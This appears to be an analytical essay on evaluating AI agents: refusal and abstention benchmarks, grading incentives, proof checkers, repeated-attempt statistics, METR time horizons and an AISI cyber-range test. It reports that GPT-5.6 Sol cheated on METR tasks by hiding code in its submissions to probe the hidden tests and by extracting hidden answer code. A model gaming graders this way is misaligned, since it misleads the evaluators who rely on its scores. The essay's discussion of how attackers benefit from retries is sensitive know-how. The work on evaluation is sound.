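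A user can check a claimed proof because each step names a rule and the facts it uses. A person or program can compare these with the original list, and a false proof will fail at some step. An answer of "unprovable" without a justification gives the user nothing to check. In PROLONG, the model could have justified a rejection briefly, since it only had to follow one chain of at most 22 rules to the missing fact. This is much harder in open mathematics, where a statement may have many possible proofs and the failure of one approach doesn't rule out the others. Failing to find a proof there doesn't show that none exists, which would need a separate proof.

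PROLONG asked the models to answer 1 if the query was provable and 0 if it was not, with no option for "I don't know". Its results show that a bias towards "no" is not conservative failure, but not how often these models would admit failure if they could. The Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10. For a user who plans to retry, that is better than a wrong verdict, because the user knows that the run produced no answer.

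### Questions with no right answer

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, which were free to refuse, on 889 questions that had no valid answer because a premise was false, the fact was unknown or the question left out necessary details. Each question was a chain of two to five steps, with the defect at the start, in the middle or at the end. A refusal counted as correct only if it identified the defect.

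Each model answered every question once without tools and once with a Wikipedia search tool, which it could use up to eight times. The table shows four of the ten.

| Model | Correct refusals without search | Correct refusals with search | Answered anyway with search | Used up its searches without answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
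| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |

Search reduced the share of correct refusals for nine of the ten models. Depending on the model, it overturned 20% to 67% of the correct refusals and turned only 4% to 17% of the other outcomes into correct refusals. The net loss was smaller than these percentages suggest because the other outcomes were more common to begin with. GPT-5.4 lost 36% of its correct refusals, but 10% of its other outcomes became correct refusals, so its rate fell by only 3.3 percentage points. Some of these changes would also have happened between any two runs, but Qwen3.6-27B's rate fell by more than half, which is hard to explain by chance.

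All ten models did best when the defect came at the end of the chain. Xie and colleagues suggest that the evidence an agent has already collected, and the effort spent on it, push the agent to complete the chain. If so, the problem could be worse on long tasks, where an agent has done much more work by the time it reaches a broken step.

When the models did refuse, they gave the correct reason 85% to 98% of the time, unlike the models in PROLONG. They had more trouble refusing in the first place. Xie and colleagues switched off thinking modes and did not tell the models they could refuse, so agents with better instructions may do better.

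On these questions r is zero, and retrying can only do harm. Qwen3.6-27B was the least likely of the ten models to answer anyway, at 26%. An agent with that rate on every question would have a 78% chance of giving at least one made-up answer in five independent runs.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this behaviour to grading. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting failure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that grade this way, including GPQA and SWE-bench. Pass@k creates the same incentive, because one right answer earns full credit however many wrong ones come with it.

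If a test deducts c points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 95% for a penalty of 19 points. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks because they expect a few separate tests for made-up answers to have little influence when many other tests reward guessing.

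Their argument explains why developers would train models to guess, but better grading only helps if a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. There is some evidence that models can learn this. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning that gave models some credit for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The tests used questions with short answers, so they are weak evidence about whether a model could recognise a fault in hours of work.

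Models with the same score can also fail in very different ways. In Vira and Harris's *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 57.6% on 285 spatial problems that a program could check. When GPT-5.2 failed without tools, it declined or returned an empty answer 68% of the time. Gemini's most common failure was a plausible answer that broke one of the problem's overall constraints. Another model classified the failures, so the percentages are rough. Still, the contrast suggests that greater ability doesn't by itself make failures conservative.

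A model may have some of the information it needs to decline a task before it starts work. *Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on competition maths. A simple classifier used each model's internal state after the question and before any reasoning to predict whether the model would solve the question, with 97% to 99% accuracy. The researchers caution that the classifier may partly be detecting how hard a question is.

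This method saves a lot of computation, but it could defeat the purpose of repeated attempts. The same prompt produces essentially the same internal state each time, so the classifier would stop every attempt at a question it had judged too hard. If the model could solve that question once in 20 attempts, it would never get the chance. The researchers also tested a monitor that looks for signs of doubt as the model reasons. Because the reasoning differs from run to run, this monitor could stop a bad attempt and still let a later one finish.

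### Systems that certify or decline

Developers can also build the option to decline into the program around the model. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) does this for questions that are hard to express in Lean. A model first answers the question. Theoria then rewrites the answer as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change between states must have a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the question. Model judges check each change, and Theoria certifies the answer only if every change passes. Otherwise it tries a limited number of repairs, and declines if they fail.

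Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. They compared it with the underlying model alone and with two simpler methods, in which a judge read the whole answer and rated its confidence or abstained.

| Method | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 185 | 155 | 30 | 84% |
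| Theoria | 105 | 96 | 9 | 91% |
| Claude Opus as judge, free to abstain | 148 | 134 | 14 | 91% |
| Codex as judge, 105 most confident answers | 105 | 98 | 7 | 93% |

Theoria roughly halved the error rate, but it declined 80 questions, and the model's own answers to 58 of those were right. Claude Opus, judging each answer as a whole, was about as accurate and accepted 38 more right answers, but also five more wrong ones. Saldivar and Slivinski argue that all nine of Theoria's apparent errors are defensible, but when they put them to a panel of four models, the panel clearly favoured Theoria in two cases, the official answer in one and neither in six.

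Theoria's step-by-step format helped expose hidden assumptions. In a test with 95 arguments that each contained a planted error, it caught 90, compared with 79 for a judge that read the whole argument. Most of the difference came from unstated premises, where Theoria caught 29 of 32 and the judge caught 20. The methods also made different mistakes on the exam questions. When Theoria and both judges accepted an answer, it was right in 65 of 67 cases, but those cases made up only 36% of the questions.

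These results come from a model that was usually right to begin with. Theoria certified 97 of the 155 questions the model had answered correctly and 8 of the 30 it had answered incorrectly. If those rates held for an agent that was right only 5% of the time, about 11% of its certified answers would be right.

Research mathematics is a harder test, and First Proof provides graded examples. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that in the first round, anyone could work on the ten problems for a week, and the organisers did not grade the results. Google's Aletheia produced some correct proofs for the project. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes Aletheia as repeatedly writing, verifying and correcting its own work.

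*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) combines correct proofs by Aletheia with proofs from the organisers and OpenAI. Experts had judged 11 of the 21 proofs valid and 10 invalid. Sun chose only correct proofs by Aletheia, so they show that it can solve research problems, but not how often it claims a false solution or declines.

Sun's checker tries to write out a fuller argument for each step of a proof. It can call a step flawed only if it can point to a specific fault, such as a false statement or an invalid inference, which gives a reader something to check that a bare "unprovable" would not. A step that it can neither confirm nor fault stays open, and the checker rejects the proof if it stops making progress. The checker rejected all ten invalid proofs but failed to pass three of the 11 valid ones. A model that judged each proof as a whole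 caught eight of the ten invalid proofs. With only ten invalid proofs, the checker's perfect record on them is still compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to 26%.

In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) built an agent in which one model writes a proof and another criticises it over many rounds. The agent accepts a solution only if the writer marks it complete and a critic that has not seen the earlier discussion approves it. They tried it on 30 open problems from researchers and received 21 reviews.

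| Reviewer's judgement | Problems |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Promising, but not fully verified | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
| No errors, but little progress | 4 |
| Solved an easier version of the problem | 2 |

No reviewer reported that a claimed solution to the stated problem was false. The partial results are a useful kind of conservative failure because they can help a mathematician decide what to try next. But two of the nine claimed solutions misread the problem, so even a correct proof would not answer the question asked. If those two count as wrong, between five and seven of the nine were right, which is far from 99 in 100. The critic is unlikely to catch such mistakes because it shares the writer's reading of the problem.

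In First Proof's second round, referees judged ProofCouncil's solutions to six of the ten problems correct, with at most minor revisions. On problem 8, the critic accepted a false proof that relied on a claim the cited references did not support. When Schmitt and colleagues later gave the proof to GPT-5.5-Pro, the model behind both writer and critic, it flagged the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It identified the gap as serious after seeing a human solution. A second review by the same model may therefore leave such an error uncorrected.

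Fresh critics helped on problem 10. The critic that had followed the work approved versions of an incomplete proof seven times, and fresh critics rejected every one. But on problem 3, the critic rejected the proof at every stage, although the referees found it correct and asked only for minor revisions.

### The cost of excessive refusal

An agent that always says "I don't know" never gives a wrong answer, but it is useless. How often an agent should refuse depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the benefit of a right one. On Saldivar and Slivinski's 185 questions, submitting every answer would be best if that ratio were below 1.3. The judge that was free to abstain would be best between 1.3 and 7.6, and Theoria would beat both above 7.6. The Codex judge would have done slightly better than Theoria at any ratio, although its cut-off was set after all the scores were known.

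Refusals also create work for people. Someone who took over all 80 questions that Theoria declined would redo work that was already right 73% of the time. In Vira and Harris's tests, one model labeled a geometry problem computationally infeasible and returned an empty answer. The problem was of a standard type that models solved far more often once they could run code.

With repeated attempts, the effect of refusals depends on whether the agent refuses the same tasks every time. Theoria declined 37% of the questions that the model had answered correctly. If it did so at random, the user would need about 1.6 times as many attempts per accepted correct answer, a modest increase in return for fewer errors. If it always declined the same questions, r would be zero on them and no number of attempts would recover those answers.

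Some of the refusals look systematic. On 65 GPQA questions, Theoria certified 34 answers, of which 33 were right, but it did not certify 26 other right answers. It certified all seven questions in general physics but only seven of 22 in organic chemistry, where the reasoning was hard to fit into its format. One of the valid proofs that Sun's checker did not pass relied on a property that specialists in the field take for granted. It did not pass because the proof never stated that property. Adding the convention to the checker's instructions would probably help more than running it again.

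## What success in some attempts shows about capability

After a checker has separated right results from wrong ones, someone still has to decide what the right ones show. For example, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes a test on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that AISI built and that an agent can take over completely in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18.

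People may take a result like this to support any of four claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can sometimes do the task | One genuine success, the number of attempts, and a check that the agent did not cheat or guess |
| The model can do it with its checker and tools | Runs of the whole system, which must pick its final result without the answer key |
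| The model will do it next time | Many runs of the same task under the conditions of use, with few or no failures |
| The model will do similar tasks | Runs on many different tasks from a defined group |

AISI's result shows that the model can sometimes take over this network. It is also strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the model can do so with a checker, because anyone running the attack can see whether it worked. On other tasks, successful attempts often go unrecognized, as when majority voting failed to select correct answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had found. Even an agent that succeeds every time at one task may fail at a slightly different one.

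### What a few attempts can show

Ten attempts leave the success chance very uncertain. If a share x of n attempts succeeded, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the range of success chances compatible with the result:

(x + z²/2n ± z√(x(1 − x)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. Three successes in ten attempts then give a range of about 11% to 60%, and 30 in 100 would narrow it to 22% to 40%. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success.

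AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the network in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three. This difference could be due to chance, since two agents that each had a 45% chance of success per attempt would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before. AISI notes that its estimates can change noticeably with later versions of the same model, so a success rate describes one version of a model on one task.

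Showing that an agent can reliably complete a task takes far more runs than showing that it can complete the task once. If an agent fails 1% of the time, the chance that it gets through n independent runs without a failure is 0.99^n. This drops below 5% at 299 runs, so an evaluator needs 299 runs without a failure to show 99% reliability with 95% confidence.

| Success rate to show | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
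|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

An agent that succeeds exactly 99% of the time would pass the 299-run test only 5% of the time. An agent must be much more reliable than that to have a good chance of passing. At 99.9%, it would pass 74% of the time. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its network, so testing one version of one model on one task 299 times could use about 30 billion tokens.

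Most published results rest on far fewer runs. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of the questions on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a test based on real spreadsheets and reports. This score is more informative than a single-attempt score for someone who wants dependable answers. But for any one question, five successes in five attempts show only that the chance of success is above 55%, and ten in ten only that it is above 74%.

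*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that testers do more runs where results vary or mistakes have worse consequences, and that they set minimum acceptable results before they begin. Otherwise, they could stop after a lucky streak or choose a threshold that the agent has already passed.

### When one success in ten matters

AISI's wide range of possible success chances still supports firm conclusions about some uses.

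| Success chance per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success | Expected failures in 100 unattended runs |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 26 | 89 |
| 30% | 9 | 70 |
| 60% | 4 | 40 |

Even at the bottom of the range, an attacker who can keep trying will probably succeed within a few dozen attempts. At the top, the agent would still fail 40% of the time, so nobody could leave it to do such a job unattended. A success rate of one in ten can therefore alarm someone assessing misuse even though it is useless to someone who wants to automate a job.

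The argument about misuse depends on the attacker being able to retry. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered an alarm. The agents also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

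Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting defenders, who then lock the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

p/(p + (1 − p)d)

If d is 50%, an attacker with a 10% chance per attempt eventually succeeds 18% of the time, and one with a 30% chance succeeds 46% of the time. Defenders who notice failed attempts therefore remove much of the benefit of retrying. But an attacker who doesn't mind which company they break into can move on to another one. With a 10% chance per attempt, an attacker who tried each of 100 similar networks once would succeed about ten times. Systematic failure protects only the companies whose networks the agent can't handle.

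### Time horizons and cheating

METR's time horizons, which summarise results over many tasks, depend heavily on the success rate a user wants. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5, which are 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) gives its 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, citing the business professor Ethan Mollick. For both models, the 80% horizon is at most about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

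METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of the tasks it was using were hard enough. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be sensitive to any broken ones. As models solve more of the tasks, the estimates also depend more on how they are calculated. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

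Cheating can affect the result much more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent program. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed information about the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

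| How METR treats runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as asked, but it may understate what the model can do, since the model might have succeeded in some of those runs without cheating. Counting it as success measures how often the model can satisfy the grader. Leaving the runs out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with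 Claude Opus 4.6.

Choosing the best of many runs makes it more likely that the chosen run exploited the grader. Suppose 1% of runs exploit the grader and score 100, while the rest never score above 80. The best of k runs is then an exploit with probability 1 − 0.99^k, which is about 10% for ten runs and 63% for 100.

With pass-or-fail grading, repeated attempts let exploits accumulate on tasks that the model can't do. Suppose that 1% of runs on every task exploit the grader. On half the tasks, the model also succeeds honestly in 50% of runs, and on the other half it never does. With one run per task, exploits make up about 4% of the passes. With 100 runs per task and the first pass kept, they make up 40%, because the model passes the feasible tasks within the first few runs and only exploits on the other tasks can add passes after that. Passing a high share of tasks after many attempts is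 therefore weak evidence of ability unless someone has read the successful runs. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review.

### Running the same tasks again

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents use ordinary desktop programs. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks, but in all ten on only about 36%. On about 42% of tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. In a separate set of three runs per task, its average success rate was 57.6%. If every task had been equally hard, an agent with that average would have succeeded in all ten runs on only 0.4% of them.

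The researchers then looked for the causes of these mixed results. Removing the randomness from the model's output did not solve the problem. It made two of three smaller open models more consistent and the third less so. Screen changes unrelated to the task also lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three attempts, from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Unclear instructions caused many of the failures. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the grader required. They also gave agents up to five retries, either telling them only that they had failed or having a model play a user who explained what was wrong. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed in all three runs.

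| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, clearer instructions helped about as much as retries without an explanation, which suggests that in some failed runs the agents had followed a reasonable but wrong interpretation of the task. The original scores may therefore understate how reliable these agents would be for a user who explains the job well. But the clearer instructions and the explanations both drew on the grader, and a user may not know exactly what they want until they see a wrong result.

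An agent's average score can stay the same across runs while its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 computer-use tasks in each of two runs, but the outcome changed on 17.3% of the tasks, about 24 in each direction. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) found that between 11.8% and 20.4% of tasks, depending on the model, received both a zero and a positive score over three runs. Loading delays and unexpected dialog boxes could change the result of the same action.

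### From short tasks to long ones

Repeated success on a five-minute task is weak evidence of success on a two-hour one. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) measured how success rates fall as tasks get longer. It used 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, divided evenly among four lengths. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two agent programs, for 23,392 runs in total. The table shows success rates per attempt with the simpler program.

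| | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |

GLM-4.5 Air ranked first of the ten models on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were almost equal on short tasks but 20 points apart on the longest. Short-task results would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing between them.

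The type of work mattered as much as its length. With partial credit for completed parts, the average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 for the shortest to 0.44 for the longest, while the score on document tasks hardly changed (0.74 to 0.71). A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

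Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster as tasks get longer than it would with a constant risk of error at each step, but their figures give this little support. They treat a task of 30 minutes to two hours as four times as long as a short one, so a constant risk predicts a success rate of p^4, where p is the rate on short tasks. Eight of the ten models did better than predicted. On tasks of five to 30 minutes, where the prediction is p^2, about half the models did worse.

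The paper also reports that the strongest models break down most often, but its measure is weak evidence for this. It counts a "meltdown" when the variety of tools an agent uses in five consecutive calls rises above a threshold. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 had meltdowns in 19% of runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, compared with at most 4% for the other eight models. But an agent crosses the threshold whenever it uses at least four different tools in five calls, which may be sensible, while an agent that keeps calling the same tool never crosses it. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 also had the highest partial-credit scores on the longest tasks.

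In an early trial of the benchmark, three models reached their daily usage limits after the short tasks but before the long ones, which inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%. Evaluators need to report unfinished runs, because these are often the hard ones.

### From benchmarks to real work

To show that a model will do similar tasks, an evaluator needs to test it on many different tasks, not just run the same few more times. For example, the steady agent always solves the same half of its tasks. If an evaluator picks five tasks at random and runs each six times, the chance that all 30 runs succeed is one in 32. If the 30 runs covered 30 different tasks, the chance would be less than one in a billion.

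Difficult long tasks are hard to collect, so evaluators often have only a few. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed how Claude Opus 5.5 might affect AI research. It tested the model's capabilities on five tasks over ten business days and called the evaluation preliminary.

Even a large benchmark may differ systematically from real work. METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly well-specified software, machine learning and security jobs that a program can grade. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when evaluators judged the work as a whole.

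OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents working alone on research inside the company completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Estimated success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam uses data like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice.

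In June, METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol would complete 11-hour tasks half the time if cheating counted as failure. Four months later, OpenAI's agents still completed fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. But METR bases its task lengths mostly on people new to the project, who take longer than experienced staff, so its tasks may involve less work than OpenAI tasks of the same stated length. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, and may choose harder ones as the models improve. The gap is good evidence that benchmark results don't fully carry over to work at OpenAI, but its size is uncertain.

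Tasks that need judgement may show a wider gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's update in November, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models more easily on work that a program can check, and repeated attempts also work best on such work, so success there may be especially poor evidence about tasks without a good checker.

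### Crediting the model or the system

MAKER completed its million moves after people had supplied the strategy, defined the steps and designed the vote. One can describe the result as a language model doing a million-step task, or as people building a system that needs a language model for one small step at a time.

People who credit the whole system can argue that no agent works without a surrounding program, and that the choice of program makes a large difference, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on *SkillHorizon*'s finance tasks. In Khanal and colleagues' study, adding a notepad lowered Kimi K2.5's average partial-credit score on longer tasks from 0.85 to 0.71. No neutral setting would reveal the model's own ability. People also rely on compilers, notes and colleagues, and still get credit for their work. For someone assessing harm, the system is the right thing to measure, because an attacker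 will use whatever tools are available.

The argument for crediting the model more narrowly is that the help people gave it may not carry over to the next task. A strategy for solving the Towers of Hanoi does not help with designing a database. The Hanoi moves had to happen in order, but the model did not have to keep track of the whole task in any single call, so the run is little evidence that it could manage a long project.

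A checker usually contributes less to a success than a plan does. Choosing one of 1,000 attempts takes at most about ten yes-or-no answers, since 2^10 is 1,024. A long Lean proof contains far more information than that, so the model must have produced nearly all of it. But two yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right option in a four-way multiple-choice question, so a perfect checker can supply the whole answer. Detailed feedback also contributes more than a verdict. In the OSWorld study, GPT-5 succeeded in all three runs on 63.2% of tasks when it received explanations based on the grader, compared with 55.7% when it learned only that it had failed.

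Experiments can separate the contributions of the model and the system around it by changing one part at a time. If a weaker model does as well in the same system, the success depends mostly on the system. MAKER succeeded with a small model that had no extended reasoning, which suggests that the plan and the votes mattered more than the model's strength. But step voting often failed on the hard steps of Checkers Jumping, so the model still has to be accurate enough on each step. Researchers could also test a system on tasks its designers have never seen and record how much new work each one requires from people. If people have to write a new plan every time, the system's successes don't show that it can do similar tasks by itself.

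This distinction also affects claims that AI is automating AI research. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, relays interviews with OpenAI's staff about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers in post-training and safety said that people came up with all the main ideas, although models helped to carry them out. Pre-training researchers had developed some solutions with Codex, and one said that the agent had suggested important ideas. The 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks therefore measures how well agents do work that people have chosen for them.
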